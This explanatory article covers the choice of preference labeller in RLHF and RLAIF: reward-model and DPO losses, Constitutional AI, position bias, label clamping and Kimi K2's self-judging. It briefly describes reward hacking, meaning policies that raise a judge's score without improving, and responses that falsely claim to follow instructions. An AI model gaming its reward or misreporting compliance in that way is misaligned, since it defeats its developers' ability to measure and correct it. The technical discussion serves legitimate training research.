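# Whether a preference labeller must differ from the model being trained

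## The labeller, the policy and the ways they can be related

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later training uses comparisons. A judge records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and the training makes responses like the better one more likely. At first the judges were people, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Now the judge is often another language model.

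The labeller could be the model being trained, an earlier copy of it, a larger model from the same developer, or an unrelated model. Researchers have only partly worked out whether the choice matters and, if it does, which difference between the two models is responsible.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. Here, an action is a whole response. The *labeller* is the model that picks the better response or scores a response. Papers also call it a judge, critic, annotator or feedback model.

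### What a preference label records

A preference label records a prompt, the response that was chosen and the one that was rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources because such positions change. The person comparing the two preferred GPT-4's answer.

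GPT-4's answer was correct (Zuma left office in 2018), but it was also longer and more cautious, and a single label cannot show which of these qualities determined the choice. That has to be inferred during training from thousands of labels.

Comparisons are attractive because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues note. Many prompts have no ideal answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One response briskly recommends practice and sleep, while the other sympathises first and then gives similar advice. No fact settles which is better, so the labeller has to decide what counts as better as well as which response to prefer.

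### From labels to a trained policy

The older way of using the labels begins by training a *reward model*, a network that gives any single response a score. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons: each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Let $y_w$ be the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of labels, $\phi$ the reward model's parameters and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss that training makes as small as possible is

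$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that the Ramaphosa answer is preferred, and the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, so training would move the scores towards the order in the label.

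A label can also be a probability, which a model can supply more easily than a person. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained their reward models to match such probabilities. Training on a label of 0.6 against 0.4 moves the difference between the two responses' reward scores towards about 0.41, whereas training on a label of 1 against 0 keeps widening it.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The policy $\pi_\theta$ writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to solve

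$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

The first term is the average score. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the policy can drift towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers. When the score rises but the responses don't improve, this is called *reward hacking*.

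Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward function $r$, the policy that solves the problem above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The quantity $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a score that comes from the policy's own probabilities:

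$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

It is high when the policy makes a response more probable than the frozen copy does. Putting $s_\theta$ in the place of the reward model's score gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

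DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities often fall, and the rejected response's falls further.

Neither loss has a term for who made the choice, so a label from a person, GPT-4 or the policy itself enters the equations in the same place. Training a policy on a model's preference labels or scores is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), and people often use the term loosely to include DPO. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, introduced the term. Its training data combined 182,831 model comparisons of harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the original RLAIF was partly RLHF. Lee and colleagues, at Google, later trained policies on model labels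 alone. They also tried direct RLAIF, which skips the reward model and has the labeller score each response during reinforcement learning.

### Who does what

Four roles are easy to confuse. A model writes the responses, and the labeller compares them in pairs. The reward model, if there is one, learns from the labels and scores the policy's responses during training. An evaluator tests the finished policy. The table shows how each role was filled in three experiments. PaLM 2 is a Google model family, in which XS is the extra-small size and L is the large one.

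| | Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | Lee and colleagues, summaries | Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue with direct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Fine-tuned Anthropic model | PaLM 2 XS, fine-tuned on summaries | PaLM 2 XS, instruction-tuned |
| Writer of the judged responses | The starting policy | Models behind an existing dataset | The policy, during training |
| Labeller | Pretrained Anthropic model | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 XS, instruction-tuned |
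| Reward model | Trained on model and human labels | PaLM 2 XS, trained on the labels | None |
| Evaluator | Crowdworkers | Human annotators | Human annotators |

The model that writes the responses is often the policy's starting point. Bai and colleagues suspected that this helps, because the reward model then learns from the kind of response it will have to score. But a different model can also write them. Lambert describes two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion version, using model size in place of a labeller's judgement.

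The reward model's relation to the policy is separate from the labeller's. Lee and colleagues built every reward model from PaLM 2 XS, which was also the policy's base, whether the labels came from PaLM 2 L or from people. The claim that "the judge was a different model" may therefore be true only of the labeller, since the reward model that scores the policy can share the policy's base.

The evaluator should be different from the labeller, because a policy that has only learned the labeller's preferences will score well when the labeller evaluates it.

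### How close the labeller can be

Everyday words are not precise enough to describe the relation. Bai and colleagues call their labeller an "independent model", and in the same section they write that the labels come from "the language model itself". Both descriptions have something to them, since the labeller was a pretrained model from Anthropic's own series and the policy a fine-tuned one. It helps to set out the possibilities from closest to most distant:

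- The same weights, updated together. The labeller is the policy in its current state, so a training step that changes how it writes also changes how it judges.
- A frozen checkpoint of the policy, meaning a saved copy of its weights. The two are identical when training starts and then diverge. In the helpful-dialogue experiment of Lee and colleagues, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same checkpoint.
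- Another model from the same base. Both began as one pretrained model and then had different training. When Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a small labeller, they used the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, while the policy began as a PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They were careful not to count this as strict self-improvement.
- Another member of the family, from the same developer and with a similar architecture and much the same training data. PaLM 2 L labelling for PaLM 2 XS is an example.
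- An unrelated model from another developer. This is common in open research, where, as Lambert describes, most of the popular preference datasets for DPO come from a frontier model rating the outputs of other models.

*Self-labelling* means using the current policy, or a frozen checkpoint of it, as the labeller. Models from the same base share a *lineage*, the chain of checkpoints each came from.

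Even a labeller and a policy from different developers can be related, because models also learn from each other's text. Tülu 3, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, learned to follow instructions partly from examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. If GPT-4o then labelled Tülu 3's responses, the labeller and the policy would have a good deal in common despite their different developers.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of link matters more than belonging to the same model family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly a judge model favours a student model whose training data came from the judge or a related model. The average score was 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the data, and 19.3% when the generator had inherited from the judge and reused the same instructions. It was 8.9% for two models of the same series and 2.8% for different series within a family. The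 judges compared finished models, so the figures do not show what a policy would learn from such labels, but they are some reason to consider what a model learned from as well as who built it.

### Differences that are not about relation

Two models with identical weights can give different verdicts if they receive different input. Bai and colleagues gave their labeller one of 16 written principles with each pair of responses, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. The policy receives no such principle when it answers a user. In other runs, the labeller reasoned step by step before choosing. For those runs, they also replaced the pretrained labeller with one already trained to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning, so both the reasoning time and the labeller's training changed.

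Access to a correct answer may be the most useful difference between the labeller and the policy. Lambert describes a related technique, on-policy self-distillation, in which one model processes the same response twice, first with only the question and then with a hint or a correct solution added. Training then moves the probabilities from the first pass towards those from the second. The technique uses no preference labels, but the model acts as its own teacher only because the second pass has more information. A labeller can have a similar advantage if its prompt contains a reference answer, or a checklist that another model wrote from one.

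Of the differences between labeller and policy, size makes the research hardest to interpret. When PaLM 2 L replaces PaLM 2 XS as labeller, the new labeller is both less closely related to the policy and more capable. If the policy then turns out better, the experiment cannot show which change was responsible. The two questions to separate are whether the less related of two labellers is better when both judge equally well, and how much a more capable or better-informed labeller adds when its relation to the policy is fixed.

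### Why it matters

The choice of labeller depends partly on money. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated that model labels were more than ten times cheaper. The choice between models matters more when the labeller has to score every response during training than when it labels a dataset once, because even a large model is affordable for a single pass. Lee and colleagues switched to PaLM 2 XS for their direct scores to save computation. A developer who can safely use self-labelling also doesn't need access to a stronger model.

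Human and model labellers also tend to make different kinds of errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but are biased. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, but consistent ones do not. If a labeller always picks the longer of two correct answers, extra labels only strengthen the reward model's bias towards length, and the policy then learns to write longer answers. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify a labeller's biases in this way. Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained for too long. Their policy began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts.

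Lambert thinks developers generally do not need to train a separate model just to label, since the leading models already have extensive training as judges. He makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information. His advice concerns the labeller's capability and does not address whether it should also be unrelated to the policy.

The case for using a different model as the labeller is strongest where the policy is wrong. Suppose the policy in the South African example has training data that stops in 2017. It answers "Jacob Zuma", and a labeller with the same weights and no other information will probably approve, so the label rewards the mistake. A model from another developer might catch the mistake if its data is newer, but so could the policy's own checkpoint with a recent news article in its prompt. Bai and colleagues say that AI supervision depends on the supervisor's capability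 keeping up with that of the model it supervises, and on the supervisor staying aligned with its developers' goals. Neither condition requires a different model, although a supervisor with the policy's own weights will also share any misalignment in them.

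## How AI preference labels are produced and which models produce them

Any language model that can answer a multiple-choice question can label preferences. The developer puts two responses into a prompt and asks which is better. The procedure is the same whether the labeller is a copy of the policy or another company's model. Details such as which response comes first and whether the labeller explains its choice before making it can change the same model's labels, so a fair comparison between two labellers has to keep these details the same.

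### From two responses to a probability

The developer first needs two responses to the same prompt. One model can produce both, because developers usually sample each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a second response rarely matches the first. Bai and colleagues generated their pairs this way from the starting policy.

The labeller then needs a prompt of its own. Lee and colleagues, who labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot replies, built theirs from up to four parts:

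1. Instructions. Their short version asks little more than which response is better, while their detailed version resembles the guidelines that human annotators receive.
2. Worked examples, which are optional. Each shows a text, two responses and the right choice, sometimes with an explanation.
3. The text in question, followed by the two responses to compare.
4. A closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=", which leaves the labeller to supply a number.

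The labeller doesn't have to write anything at this point. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and Lee and colleagues looked up the probabilities of "1" and "2". Suppose these are 0.56 and 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that don't answer the question. Dividing by the sum of the two gives

$$P(\text{response 1 is better})=\frac{0.56}{0.56+0.24}=0.70.$$

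They could instead have had the labeller write a sentence such as "The first response is better" and extracted the choice from it. They preferred the probabilities because the method is simple and records how strongly the labeller favours one response. The method requires access to the probabilities, which developers have for models they run themselves but not always for models they use through another company's interface.

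### Position bias

In the example, the labeller gave response A a probability of 0.70 when A came before response B. The developer then swapped the two responses and asked again, and the labeller gave A a probability of 0.50. The label is the average, 0.60. If the developer had asked only once, the label would have been 0.70 or 0.50, depending on which response came first.

This tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt is called *position bias*. Lee and colleagues measured it on summaries by showing each pair to a labeller in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position twice, and therefore a different summary each time. PaLM 2 L did this on 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S on 21% and PaLM 2 XS on 56%. All three labellers wrote out their reasoning before choosing.

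The direction of the position bias also varied by model. When PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first 94% of the time. PaLM 2 S and XS chose the second in 91% and 99% of such cases. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction, such as always discounting the first response, and has to ask every labeller twice, once in each order.

Averaging the two orders cancels a consistent bias towards one position, but it can't show which response is better if the labeller chose by position alone. Suppose a labeller gives response A a probability of 0.10 when it appears first and 0.94 when it appears second. The average is 0.52. If the developer keeps that label as a probability, the reward model learns almost nothing from it, which does little harm. But if the developer rounds it to a win for A, it counts as much as a label of 0.99.

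Position bias is weak evidence about whether the labeller should be unrelated to the policy. All three labellers belonged to one family, and the order of the responses in a prompt does not depend on which model wrote them. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more by content because they are more capable. If so, part of the risk in having a small policy label its own responses comes from the labeller's size.

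### The labels in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label any responses for harm. They started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. For each hostile prompt, this model wrote a response, criticised it against a written principle and revised it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions to produce the starting policy.

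Next, the starting policy wrote two responses to each of 182,831 hostile prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts while trying to provoke earlier models into bad behaviour, and a pretrained model had generated the other 140,335 by imitating examples. The labeller, typically a pretrained model with no further training, then compared the two responses to each prompt.

The labeller's prompt contained the conversation, a principle, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues drew the principle for each comparison at random from their set of 16. They also began the prompt with several worked examples, each with its own randomly drawn principle. Examples are particularly useful here because a model that has only been pretrained has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, and after a few solved questions the obvious continuation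 is a letter. The normalised probabilities of the two options became the label.

The procedure as described does not include labelling each pair a second time with the responses in reverse order. If the response shown as option (A) is chosen at random, position bias will mostly add random errors, which tend to cancel out over 182,831 comparisons.

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on labels from randomly chosen principles behaved more robustly than those trained on labels from a single principle. The labels as a whole reflected a blend of the 16 principles, many of which were near-duplicates and some of which covered a specific kind of harm. Without changing the labeller's weights, they also rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses and overreactions, and judged from reading the results that the policy's behaviour improved. They had chosen the principles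 in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes and said that a wider group of people should redevelop them.

### Reasoning first, and how much confidence to keep

A labeller can also explain its judgement before giving it. Lee and colleagues first replaced the prompt's closing phrase with a request to consider each summary's coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality and to explain which was better. The labeller wrote up to 512 tokens. They then added this explanation to the original prompt, restored the closing phrase and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before.

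Bai and colleagues point out that when a labeller writes an explanation before giving its preference, the explanation usually ends by naming the better option, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1. These probabilities mostly reflect the conclusion already written, so a probability of 0.98 no longer means that the responses are far apart in quality.

They solved this by *clamping* the probabilities, which means moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest edge of that range. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly. Clamping to 40–60% improved them further, and they used that range for their main experiments. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.98 corresponds to a difference of about 3.9 between the two reward scores, and clamping the label to 0.60 reduces that difference to about 0.4. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

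Nearly all the original values were close to 0 or 1, so clamping must have turned most labels into either 0.40 or 0.60. The labels still showed which response was preferred, but almost nothing about how strongly.

When the labeller answered without reasoning, its probabilities were much more informative. *Soft labels* keep these probabilities, while *hard labels* record only the winner, as 1 against 0. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options the labeller gave a 70% probability, for example, were right about 70% of the time.

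Another way to recover some uncertainty is to have the labeller reason about the same pair several times and average the results. If it favours A in four of five attempts, the label is near 0.80. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Bai and colleagues tested it on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with known answers, and found that averaging five attempts was slightly better than using one. Lee and colleagues found that the same technique made their labels worse. Their single attempt always used the most probable next token, while the repeated attempts involved some randomness, which may have made the individual explanations poorer. The two teams also used different models and tasks, and nobody has settled which difference explains the conflicting results.

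In the Constitutional AI experiments, the policy trained on labels produced with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels produced without it. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the runs with reasoning also used a different labeller and clamped the label probabilities.

### How much the prompt matters

Lee and colleagues kept PaLM 2 L as the labeller and varied only its prompt. They measured *label agreement*, the share of pairs on which the labeller and people chose the same response. They counted a soft label as a choice of the response with the higher probability, so 0.60 counts the same as 0.99. The table gives the main results.

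| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short instructions, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed instructions, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
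| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Having the labeller reason before choosing was the most dependable improvement, although it made little or no difference in dialogue once the instructions were detailed. Detailed instructions helped with summaries, perhaps because a good summary has to meet several requirements at once.

Worked examples improved the harmlessness labels but made the others slightly worse, and using eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen bad examples, Lee and colleagues ran ten more trials with one randomly chosen example each. The best reached 76.1%, no higher than with no examples. They guess that the labeller could already recognise a good summary or a helpful answer, and that the examples were a distraction. That fits with the pretrained labeller in Constitutional AI, which had much more to learn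 from examples.

Most of these differences are small. Each task had between 3,000 and 4,000 test pairs, so chance could move any one figure by most of a percentage point. All the prompts were tested on the same pairs, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. The drop with eight examples is too large to be chance, but a gap of half a point between two prompts is too small to interpret. Replacing PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS lowered agreement on summaries by about 15 points, far more than any change of wording did.

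It isn't clear how high agreement could go. People comparing summaries in this dataset agree with each other only 73% to 77% of the time. The labeller's 78% is about the same, but the labeller was tested only on pairs of summaries that a person had judged with high confidence, and these are probably easier than average.

Higher agreement doesn't always produce a better reward model. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The detailed prompt had higher agreement, and human annotators preferred the policy trained on its labels. Yet the reward model trained on those labels matched human choices on 74.2% of new pairs, against 77.9% for the other reward model. With only two policies to compare, they didn't draw a firm conclusion. Still, both sets of labels came from the same family of models, and changing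 the prompt was enough to make one policy better than the other. We therefore can't attribute an experiment's result to the labeller if the prompt changed too.

### Scoring one response at a time

Some developers skip the pairs. In direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues showed the labeller a single response and asked for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 meant awful and 10 perfect. They again read probabilities instead of text, and took the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by how probable each one was:

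$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

For example, a labeller might give one response probabilities of 0.20 for a score of 6, 0.50 for 7 and 0.30 for 8, which makes the weighted score 7.1. A second response might get probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 for the same scores, which makes its weighted score 7.3. If the labeller had given only its most probable score, both responses would have received a 7 and training would not have favoured either. A final step rescales the weighted score to between −1 and 1, and the result serves directly as the reward.

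Direct scoring puts only one response in the prompt, so there is no order to reverse. Because the labeller scores each new response itself, direct scoring also avoids what Lee and colleagues call staleness, in which a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. They trained two summary policies with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, one on direct scores and one through a reward model. Annotators preferred the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length.

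The drawback is that the labeller has to run throughout training, which makes self-labelling with a small policy a convenient choice.

### Labellers from outside and from the same family

Using another company's model became common soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe how a team at Tencent collected 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, with nine responses to each, and used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to rank them. For each of the 36 pairs of responses to a prompt, the model wrote out its reasoning and scored both responses, then repeated the process with their order reversed. The average scores decided the winner. Labelling all 36 pairs cost about 0.32 yuan per prompt, while three human annotators would have cost 6.3 yuan for a single pair.

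The labels were cheap, but many were wrong. When Li and colleagues had people check 500 pairs from each main type of task, the labeller's accuracy was 78% on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is about the same as chance. It tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct. The policy trained on these labels had the same fault. People preferred its responses to the starting policy's more often than not, yet the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 responses on a test of 240 prompts.

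Li and colleagues then gave the labeller the standard answer to each mathematics or multiple-choice problem and asked it to check every response's final answer. Correct responses automatically ranked above wrong ones, which counted as tied with each other. The labeller compared the correct responses by their reasoning. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% on mathematics and from 48% to 82% on multiple-choice questions, at a cost of 0.35 yuan per prompt.

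The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The accuracy figures leave out ties, and the new procedure turned pairs of wrong answers into ties, which removed some of the hardest pairs to judge. Even so, the same outside model went from useless to fairly good at judging multiple-choice questions once it had the correct answers. Before that, being unrelated to the policy had not helped it spot mistakes on those questions.

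A more recent case comes from a research experiment and not from a commercial training pipeline. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, wanted to know how to train a model on tasks with no checkable answer when expert judgements are scarce. They used a strong model as a stand-in for the human expert, with two different combinations of policy and labeller:

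- In one, the policy was Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its task was to write short stories of about 1,000 words. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 assessed each story in detail and then gave it a score out of 100.
- In the other, the policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Given a proposal for research on AI alignment, it had to plan the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same family, scored the plans after as many as 32,000 tokens of reasoning.

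The experiments also used each policy's own model as a cheap substitute for the expert, so they cover an outside labeller, a labeller from the same family and self-labelling. The labellers scored responses instead of comparing pairs, but the training algorithm compares each score with those of other responses to the same prompt. A labeller that adds five points to every response therefore does no harm, but one that adds five points only to flowery prose does, because it changes how the responses rank.

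Even a strong labeller like Opus 4.1 is inconsistent, and its scores typically varied by four or five points when it graded the same story repeatedly. Training a policy directly on Opus's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. But the same Opus model scored the finished policy, so the increase shows that the policy learned to write what that model rewards, and human readers might have judged the change differently. Ye and Benton also had to stop training when the policy's outputs began to lose their variety.

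The experiment wasn't designed to test whether a labeller from the policy's own family works better or worse than one from another family. The two combinations used different policies, tasks and labellers, so we can't infer the effect of family from the 39 and 18 points.

### A model that ranks its own responses

Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is the clearest case of self-labelling in a large commercial model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 learned mainly from automatic checks, such as software tests, on tasks with checkable answers, as in mathematics, logic puzzles and much of programming. It judged its own work on tasks without such checks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website calls this a "self-judging mechanism".

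For each open-ended prompt, K2 writes several responses. Acting as critic, it then compares them in pairs and ranks them using *rubrics*, which are written criteria for a good response. Some rubrics express the general values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, and some are meant to prevent reward hacking. Human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot can make a rubric compulsory, but otherwise K2 may weigh it against what the report calls its "internal priors". The rankings therefore combine Moonshot's criteria with preferences K2 already had, and any blind spot in those preferences affects both the responses and their ranking.

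Before reinforcement learning began, Moonshot trained K2 to compare responses, using a mixture of in-house preference data and open datasets. Many open datasets contain labels from other companies' frontier models, so some of K2's preferences may have come from those models. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also kept updating the K2 critic with results from the tasks that had checkable answers.

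Moonshot doesn't specify how closely the critic and the policy are related. It writes of K2 judging "its own outputs", but also of refining a "critic model" during training. These could be one set of weights in two roles, or two copies that started out the same and then diverged. The difference matters because a change to shared weights alters the policy and the critic at once.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes self-judging but doesn't include a test in which another model takes over as critic. Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and the understanding of what users want. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous responses. This ranking is good evidence that self-labelling can be part of a successful training process, but it doesn't show whether an outside labeller would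 have made K2 better or worse.

K2 wasn't the only labeller in its own training. A language model judged whether responses followed complicated instructions, and an additional check looked for responses that falsely claimed to. A second, which Moonshot trained for the purpose, looked for factual claims that the provided material didn't support. A third judged whether simulated attempts to use software tools succeeded. Moonshot doesn't identify the models behind these judges.

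### What developers leave out

K2's successors show how hard it can be to find out which model does the labelling. Moonshot published *Kimi K2.5* (2026) in February and *Kimi K3* (2026), which introduced a still larger model, in July. For general tasks, K2.5 was trained with what Moonshot calls generative reward models, which are language models that assess a response in words and then turn the assessment into a reward. Moonshot used them for ordinary conversation, programming, web searches and the creation of documents and other finished products. It also gave them several alternative rubrics so that K2.5 couldn't succeed by satisfying one narrow set of criteria.

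Moonshot presents these reward models as an extension of K2's self-judging. It lists the qualities they reward, including helpfulness, relevance, an appropriate level of detail and the visual appeal of what the policy makes, but doesn't state which model they run on. They could run on K2.5 itself, K2 or a separate model trained for the job, and these options differ considerably in how closely the labeller is related to the policy.

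*Kimi K2.5* does name the labeller in one case. For a set of artificial visual puzzles, the original Kimi K2 checked the policy's answers. Moonshot built K2.5 by taking a late checkpoint from K2's pretraining and training it further on text and images together, so K2 was an older relative of the policy, and weaker in most respects. K2's pretraining had also used only text, so it presumably checked each answer against a written solution or description instead of the picture. If so, the older model could be useful as a judge because it had information that the policy lacked. On these puzzles, though, K2 only had to judge whether an answer was right. Moonshot doesn't disclose whether it also used K2 for the harder task of judging which of two good answers people would prefer.

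## What the labeller's size and capability change

Larger models are better at judging which of two good answers people would prefer, at least when none has been trained specifically for the task. The table shows this for the three sizes of PaLM 2 that Lee and colleagues tested on summaries.

| Labeller | Label agreement | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
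| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so PaLM 2 XS did only about 13 points better than a coin.

A labeller could probably agree with people more than 78% of the time, even though people agree with each other only 73% to 77% of the time. Two people who each pick the better summary 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on about 75% of pairs. A labeller that never erred would agree with either of them 85% of the time, and perhaps more often on the high-confidence pairs in this test.

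Position bias may explain much of the small model's deficit. If the averaged labels from XS were no better than chance on the 56% of pairs where it chose by position, they must have agreed with people on about 79% of the rest. The same calculation gives 80% for PaLM 2 S and 84% for PaLM 2 L, which reduces the gap between the largest and smallest models from 15 points to about 5. This is a rough estimate, and the pairs on which XS chose consistently were probably easy. Still, it suggests that the small model's main problem was failing to compare the summaries at all.

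### What a less accurate label is worth

A developer can make up for inaccurate labels by collecting more of them, provided the errors are random. Suppose people prefer the summary with fewer factual mistakes on a share $q$ of pairs. A labeller reproduces each human choice with probability $p$ and reverses it otherwise. It then prefers the more accurate summary on a share $q'=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which rearranges to

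$$2q'-1=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

The term $2q-1$ is the lead accurate summaries have over inaccurate ones. If people prefer the accurate summary 60% of the time, the lead is 20 points. Labels from PaLM 2 L ($p=0.78$) shrink it to $0.56\times 20$, or 11.2 points, and labels from XS ($p=0.627$) to 5.1 points.

Training has to detect this lead among the noise of individual labels. With $n$ labels the noise is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a lead half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. For the two labellers,

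$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{XS}}}{n_{\mathrm{L}}}=\left(\frac{0.56}{0.254}\right)^2\approx 4.9.$$

In the example, the lead reaches two standard errors above zero with about 320 labels from L or 1,550 from XS. PaLM 2 S requires only 1.4 times as many labels as L. Random mistakes in the human reference labels don't change these ratios, because they reduce $2p-1$ by the same factor for every labeller.

This helps explain why the XS labels were more useful than one would expect from the 62.7% figure. The summary dataset contains about 92,000 comparisons, and by this estimate XS labels for all of them carry as much information as 19,000 labels from L. A reward model trained on the XS labels matched human choices on 66.4% of new pairs, against 74.2% for one trained on the L labels, a gap about half as large as that between the labellers. The final policies were closer still. Annotators preferred the XS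 policy to the starting policy 68% of the time, and the L policy 71% of the time.

Extra labels don't correct consistent errors, such as a bias towards length, and label agreement can fail to reveal them. If the better summary were also the longer one in 78% of pairs, a labeller that always picked the longer summary would have the same agreement as PaLM 2 L, but it would be wrong on every pair where the shorter summary was better. The calculation above fails here because it assumes $p$ is the same for every kind of pair. A bigger labeller may not fix this, since it may accept the same wrong answers as a small one.

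A labeller can disagree with people without being mistaken. On harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels matched human choices 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels. Yet human evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with PaLM 2 L's labels, and 76% from the policy trained with human labels.

### Small labellers with training

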